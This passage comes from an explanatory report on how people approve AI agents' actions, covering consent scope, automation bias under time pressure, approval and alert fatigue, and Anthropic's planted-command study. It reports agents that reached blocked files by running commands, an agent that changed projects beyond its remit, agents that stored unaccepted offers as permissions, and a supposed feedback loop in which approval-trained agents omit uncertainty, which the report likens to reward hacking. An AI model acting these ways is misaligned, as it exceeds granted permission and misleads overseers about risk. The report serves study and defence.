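| Did not take up the proposal | 96 | 24.3% |
| Revised it | 85 | 21.5% |
| Accepted it explicitly | 29 | 7.3% |
| Rejected it | 14 | 3.5% |
| Accepted it with limits | 8 | 2.0% |

Users revised proposals six times as often as they rejected them. Revision is useful, but it requires the user to think of something better, which is difficult if the request contains no alternatives. These proposals were made in conversations, and people may behave differently when an agent is about to delete part of a database.

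Even an explicit refusal can leave unclear what the user has ruled out. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex while debugging. Eventually the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that users often want the agent to find another way, for example if it can finish the task without sensitive information. They recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user might forbid an agent to open a file of passwords, or to do anything that needs a password.

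Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which the rules on an agent's built-in tools did not cover commands that the agent ran directly on the computer. An agent that could not read a file with a built-in tool could still read it by running a command.

### How far a "yes" reaches

The engineer's yes could apply to the 40,000 records on the list, to any other duplicates the agent finds that day, or to a clean-up every week. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that some offer a fixed set of answers such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". These answers set how long a permission lasts, but they don't let a user choose to delete some of the records and keep the rest.

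An agent can stay within its permission and still do more than the user wanted. One practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related problem when agents pass work to each other. Consent to a single action normally ends when the action is complete, but if a user withdraws consent partway through a delegated job, another agent may continue as if it still had consent.

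An agent's long-term memory can also turn a passing suggestion into a rule. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent offers to decline future sales pitches without asking, and the user moves on without accepting. If the agent stores the offer as the user's preference, it will decline the next pitch without asking. Chen and colleagues tested two such agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, on invented conversation histories. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had not accepted, they recorded it as confirmed information 86% to 100% of the time. When OpenJarvis stored a proposal that the user had accepted with limits, it kept the limits in only 4% to 11% of cases. These rates don't measure everyday use, but an agent with such records could later act on a permission that nobody gave.

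One remedy is to make each approval valid only for the exact action shown on the screen. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery with a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. The scan confirms who approved the original purchase, but the employee has not approved the revised one. Tsipursky wants the system to compare the final transaction with the version the employee saw, and to ask again if the supplier, destination, value or payment details have changed materially. The approval would also expire after a set time, such as five minutes. His article is an opinion piece and reports no trial.

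For the database, the company could store a digital fingerprint of the approved list and compute it again just before the deletion. A fingerprint of the command alone would not be enough, because "python3 setup.py" stays the same when somebody edits setup.py, so the approval would still be valid for a different script. The check has to cover either the script and the records it will act on, or the resulting changes, as in YoloFS.

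### How training could reward easy approvals

Users' answers may also influence how later agents write their requests. Mitchell and colleagues worry that training on tired users' quick approvals could favour summaries that are easy to skim. They describe a possible feedback loop in which the next reviewer would find less to question and approve even faster.

Suppose the database agent sometimes mentions that 9,000 of its matches are uncertain and sometimes leaves this out. Engineers stop to ask questions when it's mentioned and approve the request at once when it isn't. Training the agent for approval would favour leaving it out, even if mentioning it led to better decisions. This can happen without any developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues connect it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without achieving the purpose behind it.

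Some evidence supports parts of the loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies finding that people took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy, and that they trusted agreeable models more than less agreeable ones. Those studies looked at models' answers, not their approval requests.

Mitchell and colleagues cite no direct evidence that developers train agents on responses to permission prompts, that such training has made requests easier to skim, or that reviewers miss more errors as a result. They propose monitoring whether an agent's style becomes more confident or skimmable as its users show signs of fatigue, which would provide some of this evidence. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models, which they see as the loss of a human check. This would also reduce the influence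 of tired users' approvals.

A similar mistake can happen without retraining. Some proposed permission systems use a person's past answers to predict what they will allow. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so such a system could turn an engineer's hurried clicks into a lasting permission.

### The database request, rewritten

According to *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), data protection rules expect consent to have a specific purpose, a clear scope, an identifiable responsible party, a time limit and a way to withdraw. Tsipursky wants approval screens to show the target system, the exact change, the affected records and the consequences. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether and how the user can undo the action. A request for the clean-up, with invented figures, could look like this.

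| Item | What the engineer reads |
|---|---|
| Effect | Permanently deletes 40,000 of 310,000 customer records, 2,600 of them with unpaid invoices |
| Target | The live customer database |
| Basis | 31,000 records match another in every field; 9,000 match only on name and postcode |
| Reversibility | Restoring the 02:00 backup takes about three hours and loses today's changes |
| Alternatives | Delete only the 31,000 exact copies; move all 40,000 to an archive; change nothing |
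| Scope | This list, once; "no" rules out deleting these records by any other method |
| Expiry | An approval lapses after 15 minutes, or immediately if the list changes |

The engineer can now see that deleting only the exact copies would remove more than three-quarters of the clutter and avoid the doubtful matches. An ordinary program should fill in the table from the database and the backup system, because an agent could repeat its own mistakes. The company could also run the clean-up on a copy of the data first and count what it deletes.

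Withdrawing consent is of little use once a deletion has finished, so the request includes instructions for restoring the records instead. *Can AI be Consentful?* argues that traditional consent fits AI systems poorly because it assumes stable boundaries and predictable outcomes. A fixed list of records nearly meets those assumptions, but a standing instruction to keep the database tidy does not, and no table of this kind could describe everything that instruction permits.

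### Whether anyone would read it

People may ignore the extra detail. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Mitchell and colleagues note that explanations can also be wrong, and can lead people to agree with the agent. Even a diligent engineer with only ten seconds to answer could not finish the rewritten request, because its roughly 90 words take more than 20 seconds to read at four words a second.

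The survey finding is about records of an agent's reasoning, which can run to many pages, whereas the rewritten request is a short list of facts that could change the decision, with the most important first. An engineer who reads only the top two lines learns that the action will permanently delete data from the live database, which the original message never made clear. Salerno and colleagues also summarise earlier research that gives some reason to care about layout. Android users in some studies paid limited attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them, but other studies, of browser warnings and security dialogs, found that presentation affects how people respond.

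Not every request needs this much detail. Salerno and colleagues suggest stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. A request to move records to an archive could be much shorter, since a mistake would do little harm. Using the full table for every request would add to the repetition that makes people stop reading.

Testing the objection properly requires separating the amount of information from its arrangement. The experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) does this. Its 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four screens. Two of the screens contained identical facts, but one listed the agent's earlier actions in chronological order and the other organised them around their combined consequences, so comparing those two groups tests the effect of arrangement alone. The experiment also includes legitimate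 requests, so a screen that makes people refuse everything would not look like an improvement. With only 20 people per screen, however, a modest benefit would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between reviewers.

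## How haste changes a person's judgement of a recommendation

An engineer who reads the whole request can still judge it badly in a hurry. People make more mistakes when they answer sooner, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The drift-diffusion model offers an explanation of this trade-off and also predicts how a recommendation affects someone who sees it before the evidence.

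### Evidence, bounds and a head start

The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence. If the engineer opens some of the 40,000 records to check whether they are duplicates, each record moves the total towards approving or refusing, sometimes in the wrong direction. The engineer approves when the total reaches one bound and refuses when it reaches the other. *AI enhances our performance* (2023), a study of what people expect from AI, defines the drift rate as the speed at which the person gathers information. The separation between the bounds reflects how cautious they are, and non-decision time covers perceiving the question and making the movement that answers it.

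Someone in a hurry moves the decision bounds closer together. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* explains that this reduces accuracy because less misleading information is needed to reach a bound. If the person already leans towards approval, the total of evidence also starts nearer the approval bound, and showing a recommendation first can create that lean.

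The probability of a correct answer is

P = (1 − e^(−2vz/s²)) / (1 − e^(−2va/s²))

where v is the drift towards the correct answer, s is the amount of noise, a is the distance between the bounds, and z is the distance from the wrong bound to the starting point. For a person who starts halfway, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−va/s²)).

With a drift of 0.1 per second, noise of 1 and bounds 20 units apart, the engineer is right 88% of the time and takes 76 seconds on average, excluding non-decision time. With the bounds 10 units apart, the average falls to 23 seconds and accuracy to 73%. We can then suppose that the agent calls the records "duplicates" in its message, and that this moves the starting point 3 units towards approval.

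| Engineer | Safe requests approved | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, no recommendation | 88% | 88% |
| Unhurried, recommendation to approve | 94% | 77% |
| Hurried, no recommendation | 73% | 73% |
| Hurried, recommendation to approve | 92% | 38% |

The right-hand column is the catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer refuses. The same recommendation lowers it by 11 percentage points when the engineer has time and by 35 when the engineer is hurried. Yet if only 2% of requests are harmful, the hurried engineer with a recommendation is right about 91% of the time, more often than the unhurried engineer without one. A company that measured only overall accuracy would therefore miss the damage done by haste.

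These figures depend on invented inputs. If the lean shrank in proportion to the bounds, the hurried catch rate would be 58% instead of 38%. A recommendation can also carry real information, which would raise the drift. Participants in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* had to pick out a hostile ship. They took about 16 steps with an automated aid and 20 without it, and were more accurate with it. So experiments are needed to determine whether advice mostly informs hurried people or mostly biases them.

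### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts first judged 20 images without AI help. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images in each round. The estimates came from a working AI model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

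The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it fell on the wrong side of 25%, the proportion of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert moved from the correct side to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected an expert's mistake. The 7% is a share of all the aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so experts must have abandoned a higher share of their correct judgements when the AI's advice was wrong.

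Experts gave up a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. But their mistakes were larger with the countdown. Their new estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. Because there were so few cases, the researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same experiment, estimated how much weight the experts gave to the AI. The AI's prediction had a weight of 0.41 in their final answers without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The countdown therefore seems to have moved the experts' answers closer to the AI's without moving more of them across the threshold, although 38 reversals are too few to rule out a moderate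 increase.

Every participant worked alone first and with AI second. People who judge the same image twice often give different numbers, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that the pressure in real laboratories comes from the volume of work, and a countdown may not have the same effect.

The AI was useful on average. Experts with the AI and a countdown were 12.2 points from the truth, compared with 13.6 for experts who worked alone with no countdown. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Participants who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so an approver's confidence is poor evidence that they have checked the proposal.

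### Larger effects, and some that point the other way

Laypeople solving logic puzzles reacted more strongly to a timer. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had participants choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with no timer and others with a timer and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

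Among people who saw the recommendation before answering, 41% followed a wrong or second-best recommendation without the timer, and 59% did with it. Their average score, which gave half marks for a second-best medicine, was almost the same, at 0.77 without the timer and 0.74 with it. As in the model, most of the harm was in the cases the AI got wrong, which the average score doesn't show. The timer lowered scores much more among people who had no AI, from 0.66 to 0.51.

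The other experiment, with 159 people, found no significant effect. Participants alternated between timed and untimed five-minute shifts, and the share who followed poor recommendations was 56% in the timed shifts and 51% in the untimed ones. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked under time pressure kept up their pace after it was removed, which would have narrowed the gap. If approvers behave the same way, removing the deadline from one important request may not slow them down.

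*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, summarises two other experiments on time pressure. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues asked people to decide first, and those with more time were more willing to accept the AI's recommendation. In both experiments, hurried people stayed close to the first judgement, whether it was the AI's or their own. Haste therefore strengthens the influence of a recommendation that comes first, and can weaken the influence of one that comes after the person has formed a view.

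Other studies disagree about whether time pressure increases reliance at all, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research on both sides. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the question as more settled. It proposes a measure of how much programmers rely on AI, and tests it partly by checking whether scores are higher for people given one hour to finish a task than for people given four.

Extra time does not guarantee good judgement either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who took longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also more likely to reject correct advice. Participants in the higher-stakes group deliberated longer, yet tended to defer to the AI more when it was wrong. An anxious approver may spend the extra time looking for reassurance.

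### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described reviews far shorter than the pathologists' ten seconds in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on a claim matched the tests and procedures the company would pay for. The system flagged mismatches, and company doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Internal documents showed that doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

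A person reading four words a second can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. That time is an average, so it does not show how long a doctor looked at any particular claim, but a former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to submit 50. A person working at that speed gathers almost no evidence, so the outcome depends on the starting point, in this case the system's flag.

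Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and sped up payment for common, fairly inexpensive tests. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. A reviewer can see that two codes don't match without reading the patient's file, and if the company's list is right, a longer review would change few outcomes. But that would also mean that the doctor's signature added little, and a patient with an unusual medical reason for a test needs someone to read the file.

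Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 the federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue, without deciding whether the reviews were adequate.

### When reviewers lose practice

Skill raises the drift rate, because an expert learns more from each look at the evidence. If the unhurried engineer's drift rate fell by half, accuracy would drop from 88% to 73%, and the average decision time would rise from 76 to 92 seconds. A reviewer who loses skill therefore becomes slower and less accurate, and has more reason to accept the recommendation.

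The most widely discussed evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

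The result is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the drop was large. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and those examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after doctors began using the AI, so fatigue could explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

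In software, the evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took a coding agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers also became distant from the code they had to review and struggled to fix even simple faults. Some of this could be a sensible way to save time or a loss of situation awareness (knowing what the system has been doing), neither of which would mean the developers had become worse programmers. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same people without an agent before and after a long period of using one.

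### Making reviewers answer first

If a recommendation biases people who see it first, a company could ask for their own answer before showing it. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick judgement to make the person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it and two others. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Depending on the forcing function, people had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

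| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing functions | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing functions undid some of the harm from wrong advice, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. The benefit was less clear for the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement. The share of people who followed a wrong suggestion for that decision was 30% in the ordinary designs and 26% with forcing functions, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, forcing functions did not improve performance. The three kinds of forcing function did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than having to wait.

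Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences were not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction could therefore end up with one that makes errors harder to catch.

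Swaroop and colleagues later tested answering first in their puzzle experiment. Without a timer, people who answered first followed poor recommendations 36% of the time, not much less than the 41% for people who saw the recommendation at once. With a timer, the figures were 44% and 59%, a significant difference. But answering first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. An engineer who can handle about 40 approval requests an hour would manage about 34 if each took 14 seconds longer. The method helped most when people were short of time, which is also when a company will find it hardest to allow the extra seconds.

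One way to save time is to have only some people answer first. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would often follow poor recommendations in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of people under time pressure, answering first raised this group's accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, while the other participants gained little and mostly lost time. The analysis divided participants into small groups after the fact, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone builds an approval system around it.

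Results for AI agents' plans are weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft, some with deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The group that only identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the "what if" group, not with the group that did neither. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful.

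In a second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no forcing function. Flawed drafts were also easier to judge than sound ones in this analysis, the opposite of the raw results, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for adding such questions to approval requests. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give language models in decisions, also mentions studies in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

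A stricter approach is never to show the person the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person to settle disagreements. If each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, this arrangement is right 92.8% of the time and needs the second person in 26% of cases. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because the agent and both engineers could all confuse two customers with the same name and postcode.

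An approval request also has to include the agent's proposal, so the engineer can't judge it without knowing the recommendation. The company could still hide part of the agent's reasoning. Before showing the request, it might show the engineer three pairs of customer records from the uncertain matches and ask whether each pair is the same person. If the engineer's answers differ from the agent's, they have a specific reason to doubt the list before they see it described as a list of duplicates.

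## Why people stop reading repeated requests

An engineer might carefully compare three pairs of customer records for the first request of the day, but probably not for the fiftieth. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which sell AI agents, both name this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

Approval fatigue has at least three possible causes. One is habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps appearing, such as the same dialog box. Another is rarity, because people are worse at spotting harmful requests when they almost never see one. The third is overload, when reviewers receive more requests than they have time to check. A remedy for one cause may not help with the others. Moving reviewers between tasks, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, would show each reviewer the same screen less often,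 but harmful requests would be just as rare.

### Habituation to a familiar screen

The brain's response to a repeated warning weakens quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply after the second exposure and fell further with later ones. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) explain that the brain responds less to many kinds of repeated image. A weaker response doesn't prove that somebody has stopped reading, since a familiar image may take less effort to recognise.

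People's behaviour over several weeks is better evidence. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, found that users heeded permission warnings much less by the end of three weeks. Adherence fell more slowly and remained high among users who received "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance. Changing the appearance doesn't reduce the number of warnings or make harmful cases more common, so this result suggests that habituation itself lowers adherence. Three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes as well.

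An agent's requests vary more than a standard warning does, because each one contains a different command. But they all appear in the same box with the same buttons, so the engineer may recognise the box and not read the command. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described reading an alert the first time and afterwards remembering only that it was irrelevant, not which drugs it mentioned. The clinician said that eventually "you just click through them automatically".

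Something similar may be happening to programmers who review code from AI agents. In open-source projects, agents submit changes as pull requests, which someone reviews before the project adopts them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviewers' work to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

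Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But comments often point out faults, so a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less without paying less attention. The code may have improved, since the agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of its quality. Overload may have contributed too, because the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog.

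### Why rare harm is easy to miss

People also overlook rare targets in pictures they have never seen before. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people give up each search sooner after a long run of correct "nothing there" answers.

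It is partly reasonable to stop checking sooner. In the drift-diffusion example, the unhurried engineer stopped checking at 88% certainty. If only 2% of requests are harmful, the engineer can be 98% certain that a request is safe before opening any records, so by that standard they have no reason to look. Checking is worthwhile only because a wrong approval may do far more harm than a wrong refusal. An engineer who hasn't seen a harmful request for months has little to remind them of that harm.

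A particular kind of harm can be much rarer than harm in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An engineer who often catches deletions of the wrong records may miss the first request that would send a password outside the company.

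People miss some targets because they answer too quickly, then notice the target a moment later. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the displays contained a tool, people without the key missed 31% of the tools and people with it missed 10%. Only the group without the key missed significantly more tools as tools became rarer. Delaying an approval for a few seconds after the click, with a button to cancel it, might prevent similar mistakes. It would not help an engineer who never opened the records, because they would not have seen anything that could make them cancel.

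These participants averaged less than three seconds per display, and experts who look for longer may be less affected. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cite a study in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites later research that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

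Becker and colleagues also describe many failed attempts to reduce the effect, such as making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. One group of researchers eliminated the effect by asking which item most resembled the target, a question that always has an answer. When other researchers followed this question with a yes-or-no decision about whether the item really was a target, the effect returned. An approval request always ends in a yes-or-no decision, so it would probably have the same problem. Becker and colleagues had more success when they added displays with known targets, but the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the added ones.

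### When requests arrive faster than anyone can check them

Suppose the company now runs several agents that together send the engineer 100 requests an hour. Working without breaks, the engineer has 36 seconds for each request. At the speed of the engineer in the network example, only about 6% of requests could be reviewed in that time. Reading the rewritten database request would take more than half of the 36 seconds before any checking began.

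The engineer can spend more of the hour on some requests than on others. If 95 of the requests are plainly harmless and take ten seconds each, almost nine minutes remain for each of the other five. This works only if the engineer can tell at a glance which five need the time, but a "clean-up" that deletes the wrong records looks as harmless as the 95.

Operators in process plants have long faced the same problem with alarms. Two widely used documents, the British guide EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2, treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as acceptable in normal operation. ISA-18.2 sets the manageable maximum at about two every ten minutes, or 12 an hour, and defines an alarm flood as more than ten in ten minutes. A rate of 100 requests an hour is more than eight times that maximum and amounts to a continuous flood.

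The comparison is rough because an alarm usually requires the operator to diagnose a fault and act on it, whereas many approval requests need only a glance. The limits are also rules of thumb from industrial experience, and do not predict how often an operator at a given alarm rate will miss a serious fault. They are useful in practice because alarm designers can aim to meet a specific number instead of relying on operators to try harder.

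Some users of coding agents turn on YOLO mode to avoid the requests altogether. Otherwise, Zhong and colleagues report, they would have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Claude Code's version of this mode has the word "dangerously" in its name, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Even so, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. Some of these users may work where an agent can do little damage, so the figure does not show that all of them are overwhelmed by requests.

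### Hospital alerts

Hospitals and clinics have studied the problem for longer than software companies have. When a clinician prescribes a drug or opens a patient's record, the computer may show a warning about a dangerous drug combination or a reminder that a test is due. These alerts are a check on the clinician's actions, while an approval request is a check on the machine's, but in both cases the quickest way to continue working is to dismiss the message.

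Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to an older review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Many of these overrides are justified, so the figure does not show how often clinicians make mistakes. Similarly, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure does not show how often they approve harmful actions.

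Ancker and colleagues tried to determine whether clinicians disregard alerts because of overload or because of habituation, which the study calls desensitization. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who typically each received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. If habituation was the cause, clinicians should have accepted a new reminder less and less often after its introduction. If overload was the cause, clinicians who received more alerts, or more uninformative ones, should have accepted a smaller share.

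The results fit the overload explanation better. With each additional reminder per appointment, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The number of patients or appointments a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference, so the number of reminders per appointment seems to matter more than the total amount of work.

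But the researchers compared clinicians with one another without changing how many alerts anyone received, so clinicians with more reminders may have differed in ways the records did not capture. Overload also does not easily explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more of their reminders. The effect of repeats is ambiguous too, since seeing the same message about the same patient could cause habituation as well as waste time.

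Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The content of the messages may explain the difference. A reminder that a vaccine is due gives the clinician something useful to do for each new patient, whereas a doctor with no interest in the trial learns nothing from seeing the alert again.

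Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall and the alerts could provide little evidence about either cause. Similarly, if an engineer already approves nearly every request, their approval rate would show little sign of their reviewing getting worse.

Other hospital research links large numbers of alerts with less attention. In a British study summarised in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts in a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than ten. They also reported a greater loss of vigilance, though such reports are weak evidence of what caused it. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of patient-monitor alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects.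 In some cases, hospital staff disabled the alarms because nurses had previously been unable to keep up with them.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how people respond to a dangerous request among routine ones. The company was making auto mode the default in several Claude Code plans. Auto mode automatically reviews an agent's actions and permits or blocks them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command.

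The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to work out the rest of the comparison.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
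| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the automatic reviewer had both checked every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automatic reviewer alone. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the automatic reviewer allowed, well below their overall rate, so the commands that were hard for the program seem to have been hard for people too. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" but points out that 11% of the commands would still have got past auto mode.

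The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed the same. At the ISA-18.2 rate of 12 alarms an hour, an operator would take more than four hours to receive 50. But fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. The rarity of dangerous commands, habits from earlier work with coding agents, or a belief that nothing in the test environment mattered could explain some of these early misses.

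The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue either. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Someone who approves everything instantly will get through more prompts than someone who reads them, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group, or how the vendor decided when the dangerous command would appear.

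With more than a thousand testers, chance could have shifted the overall 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The set-up raises larger doubts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated also have a reason to be careful. Each tester received only one planted command, so the experiment cannot distinguish people who usually catch danger from people who were lucky once.

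Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was justifying a change to its own product. It does not report how many harmless commands the automatic reviewer blocked in this experiment. That number matters because a program that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

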